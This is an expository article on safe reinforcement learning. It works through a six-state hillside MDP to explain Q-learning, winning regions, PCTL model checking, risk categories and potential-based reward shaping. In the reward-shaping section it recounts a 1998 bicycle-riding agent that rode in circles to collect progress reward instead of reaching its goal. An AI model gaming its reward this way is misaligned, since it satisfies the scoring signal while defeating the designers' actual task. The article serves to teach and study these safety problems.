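# Guiding reinforcement learning with formally derived knowledge of goal and dangerous states

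## Goal states, dangerous states and learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by attempting it. The agent takes an action, observes the result and receives a reward, a number that scores that result. Nobody shows it the correct action, so it tries many and, over thousands or millions of attempts, comes to favour those that have led to more reward. Agents trained this way have beaten top human players at Go and solved a Rubik's cube with a robot hand.

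Trial and error works less well when some errors are accidents, because an agent that learns only from outcomes must have collisions to learn about them. Engineers often have a model of the environment that describes its states and what each action does. Formal analysis of the model can compute in advance which states are goals, which are accidents, and which make an accident unavoidable, although the model may be simpler than the real environment, or wrong. Researchers disagree about how a learning agent should use this knowledge.

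### States, actions and rewards

Most work in the field describes the environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define an MDP by a set of states, an initial state, the actions available in each state, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For reinforcement learning, they add a reward for each state and action and a discount factor. Their small example is a Pac-Man game with five actions and a reward of +100 for collecting the food and −1 otherwise. They state the safety requirement, avoiding the ghost, separately from the reward.

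A policy is the agent's rule of behaviour. For each state it gives the probability of choosing each available action. One attempt at the task is an episode, and the return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. The agent has to find an optimal or near-optimal policy without knowing the transition probabilities.

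A state is labelled a goal state if it completes the task and an unsafe state if it counts as a safety violation, such as a collision.

### A six-state example

In this example, a robot has to cross a hillside. It starts in s0, where it can choose the action "long" or "short". The long path goes round through s1 and s2, where the robot can only carry on, and always reaches the goal G. The short path cuts across the hill and usually leads straight to G, but one time in five the robot ends up on a slope, c, where every action leads to the unsafe state U at the bottom.

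| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | long | s1 | 0 |
| s0 | short | G with probability 0.8 | 1 |
| s0 | short | c with probability 0.2 | 0 |
| s1 | continue | s2 | 0 |
| s2 | continue | G | 1 |
| c | any | U | 0 |

Reaching G or U ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.8.

State c is a losing state, meaning that no policy can be certain of avoiding an unsafe state from there, even though a crash sensor would detect nothing at c itself. Formal analysis identifies losing states by working backwards from U. Unsafe states and losing states together make up the dangerous states. The start s0 is not dangerous, because a robot that always takes the long path never reaches the slope.

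On the long path the reward always arrives at the third step, so the return is 0.8² × 1 = 0.64. On the short path the expected return is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. An agent that maximises expected return therefore takes the short path and falls in one episode out of five. The agent has learned the optimal behaviour for this reward, because two steps of delay reduce the return by 36 per cent and the risk of a fall reduces it by only 20 per cent on average. With the discount factor at 0.8, the short path has the higher expected return until the chance of slipping reaches 0.36.

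Removing the discount would make the long path preferable in this example, at 1 against 0.8. However, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere needs discounting, since otherwise an agent may delay reaching the goal or never reach it. A milder discount, with a factor above about 0.89, would also favour the long path, but choosing that factor requires knowing the slip probability first.

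Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, study a similar small MDP, also with a discount of 0.8 and a reward of 1 at the goal. They specify the designer's objective directly, as maximizing the probability of reaching the goal without hitting a bad state. The long path achieves this with probability 1 and the short path with probability 0.8. They argue that a reward function forces the designer to express every preference through the expected discounted number of visits to each state, which does not always capture a preference for never visiting a bad state.

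### What Q-learning makes of the hillside

Q-learning is one of the basic algorithms of the field. It keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state and action, an estimate of the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

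The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. In large problems, a neural network replaces the table of numbers, and the method is called deep Q-learning.

The agent also has to explore by trying actions that do not currently look best. The usual method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. Programmers commonly start ε high and lower it during training.

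If every estimate for the hillside starts at 0 and α is 0.5, the robot's first trip along the long path changes only the estimate at s2, which rises to 0.5. The second trip raises the estimate at s1 to 0.2, and the third raises the estimate for "long" at s0 from 0 to only 0.08. But a single lucky crossing of the short path raises the estimate for "short" to 0.5. After that, an agent that mostly follows its best estimate will keep taking the short path and keep falling.

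The agent learns very little from the falls. The reward for U is 0, the same as the starting estimates, so the entries for c never change. The only effect of a fall is a missing reward, which halves the estimate for "short" until the next success raises it.

A penalty at U helps, but slowly. Suppose the reward at U is −1 and the robot can either brake or steer at c. The robot brakes on its first fall, so braking gets a negative estimate. The update for "short", however, uses the best estimate at c, which is still 0 because the robot has never tried steering. Steering gets a negative estimate only after the robot falls a second time, while steering. Some of the penalty first reaches the estimate for "short" at s0 when the robot slides onto the slope a third time, and that slide also ends in a fall. The robot therefore falls at least three times, in an environment of six states, before the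 penalty begins to count against choosing "short".

### Why the agent cannot learn of danger for free

A better algorithm would need fewer falls, but it would still need some unless it had another source of information. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a major limitation of the whole approach: during exploration the agent "will necessarily execute potentially devastatingly unsafe actions".

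*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) discusses the simplest form of the difficulty, called the Heaven or Hell problem. An agent has two actions, one with unbounded positive reward and the other with unbounded negative reward, and it can only find out which is which by trying one. Its first choice is therefore a guess, and any guarantee of good performance needs an additional assumption.

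According to them, most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every error. It assumes that rewards are bounded, and that either the environment resets after each episode or the agent can get from any state to any other. The hillside example also assumes that errors are recoverable, since a fall only ends the episode and the robot starts again at s0. This assumption is harmless in a simulator, but a car that has killed someone cannot make up for it by driving well afterwards.

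An agent can avoid guessing what is dangerous by asking a human mentor, falling back on an action known to be safe, or having the safety constraint from the outset. Liaw and Plaut observe that full prior knowledge of the constraint removes the problem, since the agent then has nothing left to learn about danger, but that such knowledge may not exist in practice. Formal analysis can supply it where there is a model to analyse, though how useful the result is depends on how good the model is.

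### Why the goal may stay out of sight

The agent has to discover goal states as well as dangerous ones. When it receives reward only at goal states and unsafe states, nearly every step returns zero, a problem known as sparse reward. The hillside task is easy, because a robot that chooses at random at s0 still reaches G in nine episodes out of ten, but longer tasks are much harder.

*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) uses a chain of states to show how slow learning by trial and error can be. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent a step forward and the other ends the episode. Only the last state gives a reward, so until the agent first reaches it, the agent has no reason to prefer either action in any state. If reaching the end takes ten correct choices in a row, an agent acting at random succeeds about once in 1,024 episodes. If it takes twenty,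 the agent succeeds about once in a million. If the wrong action means a crash, the agent in the ten-step chain crashes 1,023 times on average before its first reward.

The same growth appears in more general settings. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) considers a grid in which the agent has just enough steps to reach the goal without a detour, and finds that ε-greedy exploration needs on the order of A^H samples, for A actions and H steps. In that grid H is 13, so with four actions A^H is about 67 million. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) considers an agent that has to hit a target in space and at first rarely does. It derives a learning time that grows exponentially with the squared distance to the target and with the number of dimensions.

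Agents that use deep networks still face this difficulty. Gros and colleagues trained agents on Racetrack, a standard test in which a car must get from a starting line to a goal line without hitting a wall, even though its attempts to accelerate sometimes fail. The reward was 100 at the goal, −20 at a wall and 0 everywhere else. On one map, standard deep Q-learning produced an agent that reached the goal with a probability of only 0.5. It had started every training episode from the starting line and explored too little of the rest of the map. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises anyone with a failing agent to check whether a random policy ever receives a positive reward before changing the algorithm.

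### Three aims that come apart

"Safe reinforcement learning" can mean at least two things, and people often conflate both with a third aim, faster learning. Sauer (2025), in *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, distinguishes learning safety from learning safely. An agent has learned safety if its finished policy avoids unsafe states, and it learns safely if it has few accidents while learning. Learning safety is often enough when the agent trains in an accurate simulator and only the finished policy is deployed. Learning safely matters when no simulator is good enough, or when the agent must keep adjusting its policy on real equipment.

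Safety during training and the safety of the finished policy are measured differently. For the finished policy, one counts accidents with learning and exploration switched off. For training, *SHAPO* (2026) adds up the expected safety cost of every policy the agent uses between its first random one and its last, and aims to keep that total low while still ending with a policy that earns high reward.

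On the hillside, a robot that chooses at random at s0 falls in 10 per cent of episodes. Once it has learned to prefer the short path, and explores with ε at 0.1, the rate nearly doubles to 19 per cent. If it had somehow learned to prefer the long path, it would still fall in 1 per cent of training episodes because of its random choices, although the finished policy would never fall.

The same gap between training and result appears in a standard classroom exercise, in which an agent walks across a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping over the edge gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Q-learning finds the shortest path, right along the edge, but the agent keeps falling during training because some of its moves are random. Sarsa, a related algorithm, accounts for those random moves in its estimates, so it learns a longer path away from the edge and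 collects more reward during training. Without exploration, the Q-learning policy is better because it follows the shorter path and does not fall.

A common approach to safe reinforcement learning limits the expected safety cost and adds this constraint to the objective with an adjustable weight. According to *ProSh* (2025), such methods can converge towards a safe policy but give no formal guarantee of safety, either during training or for the final policy.

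*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sample efficiency (how much experience an agent needs) and safety as separate barriers to training agents in real use. Learning faster can reduce accidents by shortening the period of trial and error. But in the hillside example, if the reward stays the same, learning faster only shortens the time the agent takes to reach the policy that falls one time in five.

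### Where the knowledge could go

Suppose that before the robot takes its first step, an analyst has computed that G is the goal, U is unsafe and c is losing. That knowledge could enter the learning process at several points. The reward could include it, either as advice that leaves the best policy unchanged or as a penalty meant to change which policy is best. It could determine which situations the robot practises. Or a component called a shield could remove "short" from the robot's options at s0, so that the robot never stands on the slope. The four views differ over where the knowledge should enter.

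## How formal analysis finds goal and dangerous states

All four views start from the same analysis. An analyst writes down a requirement, such as never reaching an unsafe state, and a program called a model checker computes which states of the MDP can meet it, or the probability of meeting it from each state. According to the review *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), this takes automata, graph algorithms and numerical computation. The hillside is small enough to work through by hand.

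### Labels and requirements

The analyst first labels the states. A label is a simple statement that is true or false in each state. In the Pac-Man game that Goodall and colleagues use, a state has the label "ghost" if Pac-Man and the ghost are in the same place, and "food" if Pac-Man picks up the food. On the hillside, G has the label "goal", U has the label "unsafe", and the other four states have no label. The analysis identifies c as losing, so the analyst doesn't have to label it.

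Temporal logic combines labels into requirements. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". In LTL, the Pac-Man task is "always not ghost, and eventually food".

That formula joins a safety property and a liveness property. "Always not ghost" is the safety property, because if Pac-Man breaks it, he does so at a definite step and nothing later can undo the violation. No finite stretch of play can violate "eventually food", the liveness property, because Pac-Man might still find the food later.

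Safety properties are easier to check because a deterministic finite automaton can detect every violation. This simple machine has a fixed number of states and moves between them according to the labels at each step. For "always not unsafe", it needs two states, "no violation yet" and "violated", and it never leaves "violated" after entering it.

### When danger depends on history

Some requirements depend on how the robot reached a state. Suppose the robot must pass a checkpoint at s2 before it enters G. Reaching G is then a success by the long path but a violation by the short one. No label on G can express this, because G is the same state in both cases.

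An automaton can supply the missing memory. For the checkpoint rule together with "always not unsafe", it needs three states: "not checked", "checked" and "violated". The analyst combines this automaton with the MDP to form a product MDP, in which every state is a pair (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. The actions and their probabilities carry over:

P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if the labels of s′ take the automaton from q to q′, and 0 otherwise.

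With the checkpoint rule in force, the long path takes the robot through (s0, not checked), (s1, not checked), (s2, checked) and (G, checked). Choosing "short" always leads to a violation. The robot arrives at (G, violated) with probability 0.8, and otherwise lands in (c, not checked) and then falls to (U, violated). It can reach seven of the 18 possible pairs, and two of those seven contain G.

Goodall and colleagues state that, for any policy, the probability of satisfying a safety property equals 1 minus the probability of reaching a "violated" pair in the product. This makes the construction useful because a model checker can check any safety property, however complicated its timing, by computing the probability of reaching certain states. They also show that some policy that depends only on the current pair is as safe as any policy with a longer memory, which may not hold in the original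 MDP.

One worked example requires that whenever *a* holds, *b* must hold at the next step. From a state where both hold, the only action leads with probability 0.7 to a state with *b* and with probability 0.3 to a state without it. The labels of the state without *b* do not show a violation, since many harmless states also lack *b*. But the automaton records that *b* was due, so the product marks the pair of that state and the automaton's state as violated, and no policy can satisfy the requirement with a probability above 0.7.

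Without the checkpoint, the hillside requirement is again just "always not unsafe". The automaton then adds no information beyond the current state's label, so the six original states are enough.

### Working backwards from the unsafe states

To find the winning region, a model checker starts with all the states and removes the unsafe ones. It then removes any state in which every action has a nonzero chance of leading out of the remaining set, and repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. The winning region consists of the remaining states, each with the actions that never lead out of the set.

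On the hillside, the model checker removes U first. The first pass then removes c, because every action there leads to U. It keeps s0, because "long" leads only to s1, and it keeps G by treating the end of an episode as a state in which the robot stays. On the second pass, "short" could lead out of the set because c is gone, but "long" still cannot, so s0 stays. Nothing else changes, so the computation stops. The winning region contains s0, s1, s2 and G, and permits only "long" at s0.

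If a landslide closed the long path, the second pass would also remove s0. The analyst would then know, before any robot had tried, that no robot can be guaranteed to cross this hillside without falling.

Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, compute a winning region for a cleaning robot that should always keep a human in view. In one example, the robot can see the human, so its current state violates nothing. But the human may step south into a room, where the robot could not see them from its current position. The robot therefore has to plan ahead, and the winning region contains only the state-action pairs from which it can keep the human in view whatever the human does.

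Papers differ in which automaton states they call "accepting", so readers need to check the definition when comparing them. Goodall and colleagues use the word for states that mark a violation, whereas Jiang and colleagues use it for states that mark a history without one. The meanings are easy to confuse, and the main text by Jiang and colleagues mistakenly defines the region by a zero probability of "reaching" the accepting states, which their supplement corrects to "leaving".

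The result is a yes or no for each state and action. A learner can use it to rule actions out, but it doesn't rank the actions that remain. It also doesn't distinguish small risks from large ones, so the winning region would still exclude "short" if the robot slipped once in a million crossings instead of once in five.

In return, the analyst needs to know only which transitions are possible, not their probabilities. An error in the figure of 0.2 makes no difference, but a model without the transition from s0 to c would permit "short".

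*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "safe states" inconsistently, and it distinguishes safe states from viable ones. A state is safe if no failure has happened there, and viable if some way of acting can keep the system safe indefinitely. In the paper's example, a car is on a slope with too little torque to climb back up. Its state is safe because it has not crashed, but unviable because it will crash whatever the driver does.

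Unviable states are close to the dangerous states in the hillside example, but the two can differ when chance is involved. Failure is inevitable from an unviable state that is still safe, whereas from a losing state the agent cannot be certain of avoiding it. If the robot could steer off the slope to safety 99 times in 100, c would still be a losing state. A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish such a small risk from certain failure, so model checkers also compute probabilities.

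### Probabilities for each state and action

Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, is a temporal logic with probabilities in its formulas. A designer can write

P≥0.9 [not unsafe until goal]

to ask for a probability of at least 0.9 of reaching the goal with no unsafe state on the way. A step limit can go on "until", so that "until≤3" means within three steps. PCTL formulas can also contain other PCTL formulas. The model checker then works out the inner formula first and uses its result like a label.

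Yang, Raskin and De Raedt (2021), in *Lifted Model Checking for Relational MDPs*, describe the standard computation, value iteration. It gives each goal state the value 1 and every other state 0, then repeatedly applies

V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

to the states that are neither goal nor unsafe. Unsafe states keep the value 0, so a route through one of them counts for nothing. On the hillside, G stays at 1, U stays at 0, and the other values change as follows.

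| Round | s0 | s1 | s2 | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After one round, "short" looks like the better choice at s0, with a value of 0.8 against 0 for "long". The advantage of the long path appears only after three rounds. The value after k rounds is the greatest probability of reaching the goal safely within k steps, so s0 satisfies the formula above with a limit of three steps but not with a limit of two.

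Yang and colleagues point out that this is a special case of the value calculation in reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere and no discount. Without a discount, the long path has the higher value.

The program pCTL-REBEL does the calculation for whole groups of states at once. In one of its test problems, an agent stacks blocks, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9. If the goal is to have block *a* on block *b*, the program works backwards to a description of every state that is one move away: *a* and *b* have nothing on top of them, and *a* stands on some other block. From any such state, the probability of reaching the goal is 0.9 within one step and 0.99 within two, whichever block *a* stands on and however the remaining blocks are arranged. The same formula can include a safety constraint. For example, "*c* on *d* until *a* on *b*" requires the agent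 to reach the goal without first taking *c* off *d*. The program returns descriptions of the states from which the agent can do that with the required probability.

The same method gives the least probability of reaching danger when it takes the minimum instead of the maximum and starts from 1 at unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. After one round, c has the value 1. In the next round, the risk of "short" becomes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, while the risk of "long" stays at 0. A state's risk is that of its safest action, so s0 has risk 0.

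Designers need to know whether a formula refers to the greatest or the least probability that any policy can achieve. Yang and colleagues test every formula against the greatest. "The probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.05" therefore holds only if no policy exceeds 0.05. The start s0 fails this test because a robot that chooses "short" falls with probability 0.2. To find out whether the robot *can* cross safely, the designer needs the least probability of falling, which is 0.

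A low risk does not guarantee progress, either. Suppose the hillside had a ditch in which a robot could get stuck without harm. The ditch would belong to the winning region, with a risk of 0, but it would be a dead end because the probability of reaching the goal from there would also be 0. A robot that only avoided danger could stay in it forever. An analyst who wants the robot to arrive therefore needs to know both the risk and the probability of reaching the goal.

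Probabilities let a learner rank actions and let a designer accept a small risk, but the model must then have correct probabilities as well as correct transitions. The risk of an action is also calculated as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. An agent that is still exploring does not, so its actual risk can be higher than the calculated one.

### When to stop iterating

In the hillside example, the values stop changing after a few rounds. In a model with loops, they may keep changing forever by smaller and smaller amounts, so a program needs a rule for when they are accurate enough.

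Stopping value iteration when the values hardly change can greatly underestimate the risk. Suppose a robot stands on a ridge. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.999, falls with probability 0.0005 and gets off safely with probability 0.0005. Falling and getting off are equally likely, so the true risk of falling is 0.5. The first round of value iteration raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0005. A program that stops when the change is below 0.001 would report this estimate, which is one thousand times too small.

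*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that until about a decade earlier, standard value iteration in popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule and produced only lower bounds on the true value. A lower bound is a cautious estimate of the probability of reaching a goal, but for a risk it makes the situation look safer than it is.

The remedy is to compute an upper bound as well and stop when the two bounds are close. In Goodall and colleagues' version, the upper bound starts at 0 for states from which a policy can avoid danger with certainty and at 1 for all others. The program must therefore find the first group of states, the winning region, before it can bound the risk. If the upper bound for G also started at 1, it would stay at 1, because a robot at G remains there and each round would copy the old value. The long path would then appear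 to have a risk of 1. On the ridge, the lower bound rises and the upper bound falls towards 0.5, and they come within 0.01 of each other after about 4,600 rounds.

Linear programming avoids the problem by giving exact answers, though it often falls behind other methods beyond a few thousand states.

### Distance to the goal

The robot can reach the goal safely with probability 1 from each of s0, s1 and s2, so that probability does not show which of them is nearest to G. To find this, the program computes distances by searching backwards from G, which has distance 0. Every state with an action that might lead to G in one step gets distance 1, every remaining state with an action that might lead to one of those gets distance 2, and so on.

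With all actions allowed, s0 is at distance 1 from G, since "short" may lead straight there. State s1 is at distance 2, s2 is at distance 1, and c has no route to G. If the search uses only the winning region, "short" is unavailable and the distance from s0 rises to 3.

The restriction makes a large difference to a learner that uses the distance as a guide. Under the unrestricted distances, a robot that starts on the long path sees its distance rise from 1 to 2, so its first safe step seems to lead away from the goal. Within the winning region, the distance falls by one with each step, from 3 to 0.

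*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a distance, the minimum time an agent needs to arrive safely. The paper classifies states by whether the agent has arrived, has failed, can still arrive safely, or cannot. If the objective is only to arrive safely at some time, any action that keeps safe arrival possible is a best first action, and an agent could keep choosing such actions forever without getting closer. With a discount, the best policy reduces the remaining time by one at every step. In states from which safe arrival is impossible, every action has a value of zero, so the agent gets no guidance unless the designer adds a second criterion.

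A shortest distance assumes that every move goes as intended. In a grid test in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026), the shortest safe path has eight steps, but the expected number of steps is higher because the agent sometimes moves in the wrong direction or stays where it is. If each step of the long path had a 10 per cent chance of leaving the robot in place, the distance from s0 would still be 3, but the expected number of steps would be about 3.3. For "short", the distance is 1, but the expected number of steps to the goal is infinite because one robot in five never gets there.

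Jiang and colleagues use a distance for a different purpose, to guide their robot back when it is outside the winning region. They measure how far the robot is from the nearest state inside. This would not help on the hillside, because no route leads back from c.

The full analysis of the hillside, for each state and action, is as follows.

| State and action | In winning region | Greatest probability of safe arrival | Least risk | Distance, any route | Distance, winning region only |
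|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0, long | yes | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| s0, short | no | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | none |
| s1, continue | yes | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| s2, continue | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c, any | no | 0 | 1 | none | none |

### Sorting states by risk

Several recent papers reduce numbers like these to a few categories. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute the risk of each action within the next h steps, and the user sets a threshold ε for the risk that is acceptable. They then sort states into four groups:

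- Safe: every action has a risk of at most ε.
- Critical: some actions have a risk of at most ε and others exceed it.
- Dangerous: every action exceeds ε, but no violation has happened yet.
- Unsafe: a violation has happened.

The "dangerous" states do not include the unsafe ones, and which states count as dangerous depends on the user's choices. If ε is 0 and the number of steps is unlimited, the dangerous states are exactly the losing states.

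On the hillside, with no step limit and ε at 0.1, s0 is critical, because "long" is acceptable and "short" is not. If the user raises ε to 0.25, s0 becomes safe. If h is 1, s0 is safe at any threshold, because the robot needs two steps to fall and the analysis covers only one. State c is dangerous in all three cases.

The same issue arises in the example of a car at position 3 with an obstacle at position 7. If the car keeps its speed, it will reach position 5 after one step without a collision. But from there even braking leads to a collision within two steps, so the car has to brake now.

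One of the experiments uses Frozen Lake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a grid of slippery ice with holes in it. Each move has a 0.05 probability of going in a direction other than the one chosen. This experiment set ε at 0.075 with no step limit and used the model checker TEMPEST to compute the risks. At one position the agent may not move north, and the method justifies this with a form of counterexample, a set of possible paths into a hole with a total probability of 0.08. The experiments on simulated motorway driving and aircraft taxiing set ε at 0.

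In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) use a definition that needs much less analysis. An action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step, and a state is safety-critical if it has at least one unsafe action. A policy is safe if its preferred action in every safety-critical state is safe. They argue that engineers can often say which actions are forbidden in which states even when they do not know how the environment behaves.

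This definition is the same as a one-step analysis with ε at 0, and it misses the danger on the hillside. The only safety-critical state is c. At s0, "short" counts as safe because it leads to G or c, neither of which is unsafe. At c there is no safe action, so strictly speaking no policy for the hillside is safe, including the one that always takes the long path and never falls. The definition works better after computing the losing states. With c added to the unsafe states, "short" becomes an unsafe action, and s0 becomes safety-critical with "long" as its safe alternative.

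Categories can also come from hand-written rules, without computing risk. *SafetyDrift* (2026) does this for AI agents that handle data and use tools. It describes an agent's situation with three variables, including the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far. That variable never goes down, so it records history much as an automaton does. Twelve rules assign each of the 60 possible states to one of five levels, from "safe" to "violated". An agent that reaches "violated" cannot leave it, because actions such as sending an email cannot be undone. Rules like these are easy to read and need no transition probabilities. But the levels reflect what the rule writers thought was risky, whereas computing risk from the model can reveal a state like c that nobody thought to list.

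### Exact calculation and simulation

The calculations so far take the model's probabilities as given. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, point out that knowing these probabilities exactly is often unrealistic. Statistical model checking instead estimates the answer from samples.

To check a fixed policy, the program simulates it many times and counts the runs that violate the requirement. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) treats each run as a trial with two possible outcomes, so the program can use standard statistics to put a confidence interval around the observed frequency. If a robot takes the short path 100 times and falls 20 times, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.29. The interval must be valid, but the paper found that existing tools use methods that are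 unsound, inefficient or both.

The backward computation shows that the robot's risk of falling on the long path is exactly 0, provided the model includes every possible transition. Simulation can never show that a risk is zero. If the robot crosses by that path 1,000 times without falling, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk is below about 0.3 per cent.

Finding the safest policy by simulation is harder, because each set of runs tests only one policy. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe methods that instead sample the actions, estimate every transition probability and analyse the resulting model. These methods guarantee an answer that is "probably approximately correct", meaning within a stated error at a stated confidence. Goodall and colleagues suggest keeping a range for each uncertain probability and calculating the worst case. With the 100 crossings above, the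 worst-case risk of "short" would be about 0.29, but collecting that data on a real hillside would involve 20 falls.

Requirements with no time limit are also difficult to check by simulation, because each run has to end and a violation might come later. In *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) stop a run once it has very probably entered a set of states that it can never leave. Their method needs to know the smallest transition probability in the system to judge this. If that probability is 0.2 and the run has visited a state 14 times without taking an exit, the chance that it has missed an existing exit is below 5 per cent. If the smallest probability could be one in a million, 14 visits would provide almost no evidence that there is no exit.

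## First view: advise the agent without changing its task

A winning region or a table of risks may be wrong if the model behind it is wrong, so a designer may want to use it in a way that limits the harm from errors. The first view is that formal knowledge should reach the agent as advice, through extra reward during training. This reward provides a hint at every step instead of only at the end, so the agent can learn faster. The designer chooses the extra reward so that it cancels out over a whole episode and therefore cannot change which policy is best. Wrong advice slows learning, but the agent can still learn the best policy for the original reward.

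This approach suits designers who trust their reward function more than their model. It works less well on the hillside, because an agent following the best policy for the original reward falls there one time in five.

### Extra reward that cancels out

Reward shaping, the practice of adding reward to guide learning, can go wrong. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for making progress while it learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts that the agent rode in circles, collecting the extra reward instead of reaching the goal. An agent can gain reward from a loop like this whenever it earns a bonus for moving forward and receives no penalty for moving back.

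In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is high for promising states and low for bad ones. On each step from s to s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose state A has potential 0, state B has potential 1, and γ is 0.8. Stepping from A to B gives a reward of 0.8. Stepping back gives a reward of −1, which is discounted to −0.8 because it comes one step later, so the rewards for the round trip add up to zero.

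The proof that shaping of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged applies the same cancellation to a whole episode. If the agent visits states s₀, s₁, and so on up to s_T, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of s₁ appears twice, as +γΦ(s₁) for the step into s₁ and as −γΦ(s₁) for the step out. The same is true of every other state between the first and the last, so the sum collapses like a telescope to

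γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the last state has potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the episode starts, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and the policies' ranking stays the same. In a task that never ends, γ^T shrinks towards zero, so the last term disappears as long as the potentials are bounded.

The argument also works from any later state. If Q(s, a) is the best return the agent can get after taking action a in state s, the corresponding return in the shaped task is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

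Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any extra reward that depends only on the transition and does not have this form will change the best policy in some environment. A designer who doesn't know the environment therefore has to use potentials to guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

Bahrpeyma uses "objective safety" to mean that shaping preserves the intended best policy. A shaping method can have this property and still produce an agent that has accidents.

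### Why the last state needs potential zero

Suppose the designer gives c, the losing state on the hillside, a potential of −5 and every other state a potential of 0. When the robot slips from s0 to c, it receives 0.8 × (−5) − 0 = −4. When it then falls from c to U, it receives 0.8 × 0 − (−5) = +5. This reward comes one step later, so it adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 to the return from the start. The robot loses 4 by entering c and regains 4 by leaving it, even though it leaves by falling. The return of "short" therefore stays at 0.8, and "short" is still the best action. A potential of −500 at c would not change this, because the robot would lose 400 and regain 400.

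Suppose the designer puts the −5 at U instead. The fall from c to U then adds 0.8 × (−5) − 0 = −4, and the episode ends there, so no later reward offsets the penalty. Discounted to the start, the penalty is −3.2, and it applies with probability 0.2. This lowers the return of "short" to 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16, so the long path becomes the best choice at 0.64.

| States with potential −5 | Extra reward, s0 to c | Extra reward, c to U | Return of "short" | Return of "long" |
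|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| c | −4 | +5 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| U | 0 | −4 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| c and U | −4 | +1 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The potentials in the last two rows violate the condition that terminal states, which end an episode, have potential zero. Bahrpeyma attributes this condition to a 2017 paper by Grześ and notes that it is not part of the original theorem. Designers can easily violate it by accident when they derive potentials from formal analysis. For example, c and U both have a risk of 1, so multiplying every state's risk by −5 gives the potentials in the last row.

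Giving all terminal states the same potential does not solve the problem either, because the last term, γ^T Φ(s_T), also depends on when the episode ends. With a potential of −5 at both G and U, the return of "short" is −3.04 and that of "long" is −1.92. The long path has the higher return only because it delays the penalty for longer. If the robot could stay in a harmless ditch forever, it would never receive the penalty, and its return of 0 would be higher than that of either path.

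The −5 at U does make the robot take the long path, but it does so by acting as an ordinary penalty of 4 for falling, which changes the task.

### Advice as a first guess

Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for Q-learning with a table, shaping with a potential has the same effect as choosing different starting estimates. One agent starts with all its estimates at 0 and receives the extra reward, while another receives no extra reward but starts with Φ(s) as its estimate for every action in state s. Bahrpeyma explains that if both agents have the same experiences, their estimates always differ by Φ(s), and they make the same choices under greedy or ε-greedy exploration.

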